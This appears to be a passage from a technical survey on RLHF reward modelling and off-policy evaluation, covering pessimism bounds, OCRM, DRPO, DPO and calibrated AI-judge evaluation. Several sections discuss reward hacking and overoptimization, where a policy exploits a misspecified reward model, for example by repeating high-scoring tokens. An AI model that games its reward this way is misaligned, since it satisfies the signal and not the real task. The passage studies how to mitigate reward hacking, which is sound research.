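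Afrin and Shihab checked the bounds in 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, and all the average results stayed within them. They then used five reward models from three families to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers exactly. The average of all five models selected a correct answer for 12 of 120 test problems, although 44 had at least one correct candidate. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other combination rule, including the minimum, was clearly better than the average. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the experiment gives limited evidence about stronger models. Afrin and Shihab also tried to estimate a guaranteed error limit from 80 labelled pairs of answers, but it was too wide to be useful.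 They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### When pessimism has a guarantee

The theory of pessimistic offline learning replaces ensemble disagreement with a proven limit on the error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract an amount $\Gamma(a)$ from the estimated reward of each action $a$. They require that, with high probability, $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the estimation error for every action at once. In a one-step problem, let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest value of $\hat r - \Gamma$, and let $a^*$ be the truly best action. Then

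$$r^*(\hat a) \ge \hat r(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat r(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*) \ge r^*(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The first and last steps hold because no error exceeds $\Gamma$, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best action. The data must cover that action well but need not cover the bad ones. In longer problems, the data must cover the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Otherwise, $\Gamma$ is large there and the guarantee is weak.

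In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend the theory to reward models trained on comparisons. They construct cases where choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons there are. If the data cover good responses adequately, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

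These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so $\Gamma$ can measure how well the data cover a response's features. In a simple version of the formula used by Jin and colleagues, $\Gamma$ is ten times larger for a feature that never appears in the data than for one with 100 examples. $\Gamma$ stays large for the unseen feature even if every reward model gives the same prediction. But a language model's features come from pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such bounds account for the finite number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about those features.

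*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on recorded data can increase reward hacking when a reasoning model later trains on its own outputs.

### Pessimism and doubly robust correction

Pessimism can change which responses the policy prefers without any new labels, but it does not measure how wrong the reward model is. If C's true reward were 0.9 and the ensemble's three scores for it were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, taking the minimum would still rank B first, so the policy would miss a better response. A doubly robust correction compares the prediction with C's observed reward, so it can distinguish a good response from an overrated one. It also works when every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, because the residual depends on the observed reward rather than on disagreement among the members.

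If C is missing from the log, the correction cannot detect the error. A pessimistic rule can still keep the policy away from C, provided its uncertainty estimate reflects the missing data.

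## Importance weights in preference training: two methods

Importance weights can help train a language model as well as estimate its value. Two methods from 2025 apply them to existing human comparisons. Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) refits the reward model for the responses that the current policy generates (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), from Xu and colleagues, leaves the preference model unchanged and adds weighted residuals to the training objective.

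### Why more comparisons do not fix the reward model

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rewards. Training then finds the best compromise, which depends on how common each kind of response is in the data. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters with the lowest expected Bradley-Terry loss on responses from the starting policy $\pi_1$, and let $\theta^*$ be those with the lowest expected loss $L_\pi$ on responses from the current policy $\pi$. By definition,

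$$L_{\pi}(\theta_1) \ge L_{\pi}(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are usually equal only before training changes the policy. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy brings the fitted parameters closer to $\theta_1$, the wrong target.

Suppose summaries come in three lengths, and the reward model can only multiply the length by a number $\theta$.

| Summary | True reward | Starting policy | Trained policy |
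|---|---|---|---|
| Short (length 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Medium (length 2) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Long (length 3) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the best fit is $\theta = 0.56$, because most pairs of different lengths contain a short summary and a better medium one. KL-penalized training with $\tau = 0.245$ then produces the trained policy in the last column. Its average score is 0.51 higher than the starting policy's, but its true value is still 0.45. On the trained policy's own summaries, the best fit is $\theta = -0.56$, so the reward model should now favour shorter summaries. A model with a separate score for each length would learn from the original comparisons that medium summaries are best, so the change in policy would not matter.

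### Reweighting the comparisons

OCRM gives each old comparison a weight based on how likely the current policy is to write both of its responses:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c|x)\,\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_1(y_c|x)\,\pi_1(y_r|x)}, \qquad \hat L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\ell_j(\theta).$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $\ell_j$ is the usual loss on comparison $j$. The probability that a person prefers one response to the other is the same under both policies, so it cancels. In the example, a comparison between a medium and a long summary has weight 10, one between a short and a medium summary has weight 0.1, and one between a short and a long summary has weight 1. With enough of the old comparisons, the weighted fit gives $\theta = -0.56$ without any new labels.

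The corrected model is still a straight line. If the developer refits it after every small policy update, training stops when short and long summaries are equally common, because the best slope is then zero. At that point the policy writes medium summaries 59% of the time and has a value of 0.59, while always writing medium summaries would give 1. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama likewise note that their correction does not guarantee an optimal policy.

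They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so the error bound approaches zero with enough data, but the bound is also proportional to $W$. If $\mathfrak{R}_N$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, a tenfold increase in $W$ requires a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

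Weights on text quickly become too large for this bound to be useful. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the 278,496 comparisons used in the language-model experiments, the last term alone is about $0.005\,WC$, which exceeds the largest possible loss once $W$ passes about 200. In the earlier 200-token example, a single response had a weight of about 17,000.

### Flattened weights and staged training

To reduce the variance, the researchers replaced the weights with

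$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{P_\pi}{\alpha P_1 + (1-\alpha)P_\pi}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\quad \eta = 0.001,$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of the pair under the current and starting policies. The mixture in the denominator limits the ratio to 10, and raising 10 to the power 0.001 gives 1.0023. No comparison can therefore count more than 0.23% above the normal weight of 1. At the other end, a pair with an original weight of $e^{-100}$ still counts about 0.90. The weighted loss in these experiments was thus close to the ordinary loss, and most of the bias that exact weights would remove could have remained.

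Retraining the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so OCRM works in stages:

1. Train the reward model on comparisons of the starting policy's responses.
2. Train the policy against it until the policy has generated 100,000 responses.
3. Compute new weights for the original comparisons and retrain the reward model.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and train the policy again.

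Training a 1-billion-parameter model in three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for the standard method. For each retraining, computing the weights took about 10 minutes and fitting the reward model took another 42.

### The ratios already used in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, also uses probability ratios, but for a different purpose. PPO samples a batch of responses and then updates the policy several times on that batch. After the first update, the current policy $\pi$ differs from the policy $\pi_{\rm old}$ that generated the responses. PPO therefore multiplies each response's advantage, roughly its score minus the expected score for that prompt, by $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\rm old}(y|x)$. It also limits the effect of ratios far from 1.

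Response C from the earlier example has a true reward of 0.2 but a predicted reward of 0.9. If $\pi_{\rm old}$ generates it 50% of the time and the current policy 60%, the ratio is 1.2. C then contributes 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the estimated average score, just as it would with fresh samples from the current policy. Its true contribution is only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The ratio fully corrects for the change of policy but leaves the reward model's error unchanged.

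Some training systems don't need this correction, or need a different one. *CoScale-RL* (2026) makes one update per batch, so the ratio between the old and current policies is always 1, but it adds another ratio because its sampling and training software give slightly different probabilities. In *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), some training responses come from a stronger expert model, so the expert's probability goes in the denominator. OCRM can be combined with any of these ratios because it changes the scores.

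### Results for summaries and chatbots

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used the design of the 2022 overoptimization experiment. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons and also served as the measure of true quality. The table shows how often this reward model scored a policy's response above the dataset's reference response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

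| Task and model | Starting policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

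The 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM. Each of the other rows reports a single run. The gains over PPO were large for summaries but only about 3 points for chatbots. In a separate summarization run where GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training data and made the final judgments, OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Extending another run from three stages to five raised its win rate from 71.7% to 74.9%, with almost no gain from the last stage.

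OCRM changes several parts of training at once, so the researchers also tested some of them separately.

| Training method (Pythia 1B, one run each) | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset of its value network, which predicts average scores | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. The other 4.2 points could come from the weights, retraining the reward model, or chance differences between runs. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would have helped separate these explanations, but the published comparisons do not include one. Changing the exponent $\eta$ did not separate them either. With the mixture turned off, the win rate was 74.3% for an exponent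 of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the moving reference. They found that it leads training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters have little effect on the score, and that the reward model is more accurate there. Penalizing steep gradients directly worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also leave the reward model unchanged. Their method gives a response less influence if a small change to the reward model's final layer would reverse whether it scores above or below average. The method had the highest win rate in most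 of their tests on summaries and chatbot answers.

The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a small simulation in which each action is a pair of numbers. The simulation used exact weights, without flattening, and a reward model too simple to represent the true reward. OCRM came close to the best policy in three stages, while PPO stopped improving early.

To keep the reward model current, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives it access to the policy's internal activity during training.

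### DPO and errors in the reference policy

DPO follows from the solution to the KL-penalized objective, in which each response has a probability proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO puts this expression into the loss and trains the policy directly, without a reward model. However, its implied rewards depend on the reference probabilities, so errors in those probabilities affect what the policy learns.

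DPO is also prone to overoptimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain that its loss acts like a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference. Further away, training can raise the probability of responses that are absent from the preference data. They multiply DPO's loss by the same pair weight as in OCRM and prove that this restores the effect of the KL penalty if both policies can produce the same responses. They also limit the weights, because extreme values could make training unstable.

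### Doubly robust preference optimization

DRPO trains the policy to maximize the probability that its response is preferred to one from the reference policy. This does not require the Bradley-Terry model, so it allows for circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Each record holds a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the reference policy, and a result $z$, which is 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 if $y_2$ won. Let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be the predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and let $w_a = \pi(y_a|x)/\hat\pi_{\rm ref}(y_a|x)$ be the weight of response $y_a$, where $\hat\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the analyst's version of the reference policy. The three estimators average the following quantities over the records:

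$$\text{DM} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big], \qquad \text{IS} = \frac{1}{2}\big[w_1 z + w_2(1-z)\big],$$

$$\text{DR} = \text{DM} + \frac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)\big[z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The direct method compares each new response with the two logged ones, and the doubly robust correction depends on how far the recorded result was from the reward model's prediction.

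Suppose $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and the preference model gives $y_1$ a 70% chance of winning. If $y_1$ wins, the residual is 0.3 and the correction is ½ × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.375. If it loses, the residual is −0.7 and the correction is −0.875. When the true chance is 70%, the corrections average to zero. When the true chance is 40%, they average −0.375, which lowers the estimate because the model overrated a response that the target policy favours. If the two weights are equal, the correction is zero whatever the result, because the target policy has changed the probability of both responses by the same factor.

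Lin and colleagues had already proposed a doubly robust training objective for texts with numerical ratings. They assign texts to readers at random, so they know the propensities, and a wrong prediction model causes no bias. The prediction model can therefore learn from other data in which readers chose their own texts. The method reduces variance if the model predicts ratings reasonably well and the developer generates many more texts than people have rated. The method's overlap assumption is hard to satisfy literally. If readers receive texts from a fixed collection, every text outside it has a propensity of zero, and a language model mostly writes texts that are in no collection.

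### What the bounds promise

Xu and colleagues compare how far the policies trained by each method can fall short of the best policy. Let $e_r$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error and $e_{\rm ref}$ the root-mean-square relative error in the reference probabilities. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $v$ a measure of the complexity of the set of possible policies, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the bounds are, leaving out a smaller term in $v/n$,

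$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DRPO:}&\quad O\big(\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + e_{\rm ref}\,e_r\big)\\
\text{PPO:}&\quad O\big(\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + e_r\big)\\
\text{DPO:}&\quad O\big(e^{-c/\beta} + \beta^{-1}\sqrt{v/n} + e_{\rm ref}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The product in the first line has the same source as the bias of the doubly robust estimator for contextual bandits. If both errors are 0.1, DRPO's error term is 0.01, while the terms for PPO and DPO are 0.1. When the reference probabilities are exact, DRPO's error term disappears even if the reward model is wrong.

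The notation omits constants that depend on overlap. The proofs assume that no importance weight exceeds a limit $W$. With $W$ written out, DRPO's error term is proportional to $W e_{\rm ref}\,e_r$ and PPO's to $\sqrt W e_r$. Ignoring other constants, DRPO's term is smaller only if $e_{\rm ref}$ is below $1/\sqrt W$. If $W$ is 10,000, the reference probabilities must be accurate to within about 1%. The sampling term $\sqrt{v/n}$ is also multiplied by at least $W$ for DRPO, but not for PPO. DRPO therefore has a clear theoretical advantage when overlap is good, but its guarantee can be weaker than PPO's when the policy moves far from the data.

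The DPO bound has stricter conditions. One is that some policy in the set can express the true reward through DPO's formula. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the case where no policy in the set can. DPO then solves the wrong estimation problem, even if the reference probabilities are exact.

### The test with known preferences

To test double robustness, Xu and colleagues used language models that complete IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, which favoured positive reviews. They trained a policy with DPO and calculated that its reviews beat the reference policy's with probability 0.681. They then estimated this number from logged comparisons in 500 simulations, with each combination of right and wrong reference policy and preference model. The wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning on reviews.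 The wrong preference model predicted a random probability.

With a 125-million-parameter model, the error was much larger when both parts were wrong than in the other three cases, and it hardly fell beyond 800 records. The researchers repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the larger model's estimates.

| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 records | 1,000 records | 3,000 records |
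|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

Having either the preference model or the reference policy correct clearly helps. But when only the reference policy is correct, the error levels off near 0.13, although in theory it should fall towards zero. The likely cause is that the code caps the importance weights at 100 when the reference policy is correct and at 40 when it is wrong. These caps limit the variance but leave some of the preference model's bias uncorrected.

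The errors of a random preference model are also easier to correct than those that arise in training. Its predictions average 0.5 for every pair, so it is uninformative everywhere but not especially wrong about the responses that the target policy favours. Suppose the target policy writes a response 60% of the time, the reference policy writes it once in 5,000 times, and it truly wins 30% of comparisons. A random model overstates the target policy's win probability by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average. A model that predicts a 90% chance of winning for that response overstates it by 0.36. The response has a weight of 3,000, so if weights are capped at 100, the correction removes only one-thirtieth of either error.

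The limits during training were much tighter, at 0.04 and 2.5. Response C in the earlier example has a weight of 30, so the upper limit would leave only a twelfth of its correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, even with these limits, weights can cause high variance when the policy moves far from the reference.

### Results on real preference data

Xu and colleagues trained summarization models on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. DRPO beat both PPO and DPO by a wide margin. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the result partly to an inaccurate reference policy, which hurts DPO more than DRPO. But the true preference probabilities for these posts are unknown, so the result cannot show whether the preference model was accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

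On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue dataset, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and did about as well as DPO. DRPO with a more general preference model did best. PPO was very sensitive to the reward model here. When the reward model was overtrained, the policy repeated high-scoring tokens, so the researchers used an earlier version of the reward model with 72.1% accuracy.

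A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family judged these comparisons, so the win rates are themselves direct-method estimates, with no correction from human labels. For summaries, it was instructed to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea. In one published example, both summaries misreported who had sent some photographs to whom. The judge preferred DRPO's summary and praised its clarity without mentioning the mistake.

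The researchers also tested the dialogue models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. All the trained models did poorly against the benchmark's usual reference answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, so the researchers replaced them with answers from the model before preference training. *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, the slides for the paper by Xu, Ye and colleagues, gives win rates adjusted for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

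| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 86.9% |
| DRPO | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 85.1% |
| DPO | 83.9% |
| RSO | 80.6% |
| IPO | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 75.9% |
| CPO | 73.6% |

Dr. DPO, like rDPO and cDPO, is a version of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels. Despite its name, it is not doubly robust. Xu and colleagues point out that HH probably contains many unreliable labels and expect DRPO to improve with a preference model that allows for them, but they did not test this. On HH, handling noisy labels may have mattered more than correcting the preference model with weighted residuals.

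### Responses that the data do not contain

For responses missing from the data, OCRM has no comparisons to reweight and DRPO has no residuals, so both methods rely on what their models predict from other responses.

In the example with three lengths, suppose the starting policy never writes long summaries. Then only comparisons between short and medium summaries are informative, and medium summaries win 73% of them. OCRM's best fit is $\theta = 1$ whatever weights it gives these comparisons, so the corrected reward model still scores long summaries highest. With the same reward model, DRPO's residuals average zero, and its objective also favours long summaries.

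## Comparing five language models with a cheap judge

If a log contains few of the responses that a new model typically writes, an evaluator can run the model on the same prompts and have an AI judge score its answers. Landesberg and Narayan compared this form of the direct method with importance sampling and doubly robust estimation on five language models. The direct method ranked the models slightly more accurately than doubly robust estimation, which they had expected to do best. Importance sampling ranked them no better than guessing.

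### The experiment

The researchers took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies answered every prompt.

| Policy | How it differs from the logging policy |
|---|---|
| Logging policy | Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt |
| Copy | Same model and prompt, different random seed |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Parallel-universe prompt | Instructions to imagine many possible replies and choose the one that most improves the user's life |
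| Unhelpful prompt | Instructions to confuse and mislead the user |

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. The researchers gave both models the same instructions to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, then divided the ratings by 100. GPT-5 labelled every answer, so the researchers knew each policy's true average and could hide some of the labels from the estimators. They tested 13 estimators with 500 to about 5,000 prompts and with 5% to 100% of the labels revealed, repeating each combination with 50 random seeds.

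### Calibrating the judge

Calibration uses the responses that have both a judge score and a trusted label to learn a function $f$ that converts a judge score into an expected label. This is needed because a judge score of 80 may not correspond to a trusted label of 0.80. The direct method then applies $f$ to the judge scores of the target policy's new responses and averages the results.

Landesberg and Narayan fit $f$ by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never falls as the judge score rises. Suppose responses with judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have labels of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The middle two labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.65. The average of all four values is still 0.65, because isotonic regression preserves the average label of the data it fits.

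A second version also uses response length, because AI judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. It fits a smooth curve to predict the label from judge score and length, ranks the responses by this prediction, and applies isotonic regression to the ranks.

Isotonic regression is flat outside the range of the labelled data. In the example, a response with a judge score of 20 would get a predicted label of 0.5, the same as one with a score of 60.

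### Rankings and intervals

The table gives each estimator's average results over all sample sizes and label fractions. Self-normalized importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights.

| Estimator | Pairs ranked correctly | Best policy identified | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Direct, calibrated | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Direct, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |
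| Self-normalized IS | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| IS with stabilized weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| DR with raw weights | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| DR with stabilized weights and length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |

Five policies form ten pairs, and four of these include the unhelpful policy. An evaluator who ranked that policy last and guessed the order of the rest would get 70% of pairs right on average. Both versions of importance sampling did much worse, so they could not reliably identify even the unhelpful policy, which was meant to mislead people. Another pair compares the logging policy with its own copy, and their averages can differ only by chance.

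Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the rankings. Raw judge scores already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, but calibration cut the RMSE by about 70%. The RMSE and the interval results below leave out the unhelpful policy.

Nominal 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value. They reflected only the random variation in the judge's scores and extended about 0.008 either side of the estimate, while the estimate was typically wrong by about 0.083. Scoring more responses would narrow the intervals but leave the bias unchanged. Landesberg and Narayan report that Chen, Lu and colleagues also found 0% coverage for uncorrected scores from a biased judge (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

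Intervals that treated the fitted function $f$ as exact still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about $f$ made up about 90% of the total variance. The researchers therefore resampled the prompts 2,000 times, refitted $f$ each time, and corrected each estimate with the average residual on randomly chosen labelled responses. This raised coverage to about 95%. Their software package, *CJE*, also reports differences between policies, with intervals that include the uncertainty about $f$.

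With all the prompts and 5% of the labels, the calibrated direct method ranked 99% of pairs correctly for about \$4, compared with \$55 for labelling every response with GPT-5. A formula that balances the cost of labels against the variance they remove gave a labelling share of about 17% for the 1,000-prompt case, more than three times the 5% used for this result.

### What calibration takes from the logging policy

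Another way to correct a judge is to treat it like a medical test with known error rates. Suppose the judge approves a fraction $s$ of good responses and rejects a fraction $t$ of bad ones. If a share $\theta$ of all responses are good, the judge approves a share $p = s\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

The denominator in this correction is zero when the judge guesses at random. Landesberg and Narayan tested the correction on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, where the denominator averaged 0.41, so an error in $p$ became about 2.4 times as large in $\theta$. At its best setting, the correction had an RMSE of 0.061, compared with 0.004 for calibration.

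Calibration lost this advantage when the labelled data had a different mix of outcomes from the test data. The first response won about 51% of the test pairs. When the researchers chose labelled data in which it won 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimate was wrong by about 0.14, while the bias of the medical-test method averaged less than 0.007.

The difference arises because $f$, the average label among responses with a given judge score, depends on how common good responses are, while the judge's error rates $s$ and $t$ do not. A score of 80 is stronger evidence of quality if most responses are good. A new policy that is much better or worse than the logging policy can therefore invalidate the calibration even if $s$ and $t$ stay the same.

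### Why weighting failed

Importance sampling requires the probability that each model would write each logged response. The researchers computed this by teacher forcing, in which a model is given a finished response and the probability it assigns to each token is recorded. Small differences in these probabilities multiply, as in the earlier 200-token example, and the raw weights ranged from about $10^{-130}$ to 100.

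| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilized | Coverage | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Parallel-universe prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful prompt | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

For the copy, every weight should have been exactly 1 and the effective sample size 100%. It was 26%, so the recorded probabilities must have been inaccurate. Landesberg and Narayan suggest rounding differences and inconsistent results from the hosting service as possible causes. In a 300-token response, independent random errors of only about 7% in each token's probability ratio would reduce the effective sample size to about 26%.

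For the larger model, the effective sample size was 0.7%, or about 35 of 4,961 responses. To stabilize the weights, the researchers replaced each one with a value that depends only on the judge's score. They fitted one set of weights that rises with the score and another that falls, then blended these with a third set, in which every weight is 1, to minimize the variance.

Stabilization raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy but barely improved the rankings. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the estimate stays close to the unweighted average of the logged rewards. That average estimates the logging policy's value, whichever policy is being evaluated. This probably explains how stabilized importance sampling could have a low RMSE but rank the policies no better than chance, since the policies included in the RMSE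 all had values near the logging policy's.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of logged responses that were typical of the target policy. A response counted as typical if its tokens were, on average, about as predictable to that policy as those in the most predictable 90% of its own responses. Coverage was between 19% and 49% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. For the copy, it was 80% when it should have been about 90%, which is another sign of inaccurate probabilities.

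### A lower bound on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a limit on the precision of importance sampling. Let $T$ be a set of prompts and responses that matter for the target policy, such as its typical ones. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the target policy's output falls in $T$, and $\beta$ the probability that the logging policy's output does. With $n$ logged responses,

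$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat V_{\rm IS}) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

The first factor is sampling noise, where $\sigma_T^2$ is the smallest variance of the trusted label for a fixed response in $T$. The second is the penalty for poor coverage. A share $\beta$ of the records fall in $T$, and their weights average $\alpha/\beta$, so the mean squared weight is at least $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2 = \alpha^2/\beta$. The penalty is the square root of this bound, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$. If $T$ contains only response C from the earlier example, $\alpha$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.02 and the penalty is 4.2. It would be 0.77 if the logging policy produced C as often as the target policy does. In the third factor, $\chi^2$ measures how much the relative frequencies of responses within $T$ differ between the two policies, and it is zero if they are the same.

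The error factor in the table combines the second and third factors. It is about 61 for the parallel-universe prompt. Because the standard error falls with the square root of $n$, offsetting that factor would take about 3,700 times as many records in the log.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage, but their figures suggest the mismatch within $T$ mattered more. Even for the larger model, which had the lowest coverage, the coverage penalty is only $0.9/\sqrt{0.19} = 2.1$. The parallel-universe prompt had the best coverage of the three changed policies but the largest error factor. Errors in the token probabilities may also have inflated the measured mismatch, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two problems.

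The bound also gives no information if a response always receives the same label, because $\sigma_T$ is then zero. GPT-5's ratings had some randomness, but it rated each response only once, so the experiment did not measure $\sigma_T$. The proof assumes exact importance weights. Stabilized weights can reduce the variance below the bound, but they bias the estimate towards the logging policy's value.

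A simulation with exact probabilities shows that long responses can make importance sampling inaccurate even without measurement errors. When the policies differed moderately or greatly, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The RMSE of importance sampling rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the direct method's stayed near 0.01. When the policies differed only slightly, coverage stayed high and importance sampling did much better. However, the reward in this simulation depended only on the first token, so the probability ratios of the other 399 added only noise, and an estimator that weighted by the first token alone would have avoided the problem.

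### Why the doubly robust estimate matched the direct method

The doubly robust estimators used the new responses as well as the log. With raw weights, their correction added so much noise that ranking accuracy fell to 78.3%. With stabilized weights and response length, accuracy was 94.1%, 0.3 percentage points below the best direct method, which needs no token probabilities. The doubly robust intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

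Landesberg and Narayan conclude that with poor overlap, the doubly robust estimate is roughly the direct method plus noise. But their correction used the difference between two versions of $f$, one fitted on all the labelled responses and the other without the part of the data containing the response in question. The usual correction is a weighted average of trusted labels minus predictions. The difference between the two versions of $f$ is usually small and gives little information about the judge's errors. The experiment therefore shows that bad weights can spoil a good direct estimate, but it does not test whether weighted trusted labels could have corrected a bad one.

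### The transport test

The direct method's estimate is right on average if the calibration transports to the target policy, which means that its average residual there is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,Y - f(S)\,\big] = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the trusted label and $S$ the judge's score. The left side is the true value minus the direct method's estimate. To test this condition, an evaluator obtains trusted labels for some of the target policy's own responses and checks whether the average residual differs significantly from zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If a policy fails, they advise recalibrating with labels from that policy or not reporting a value for it.

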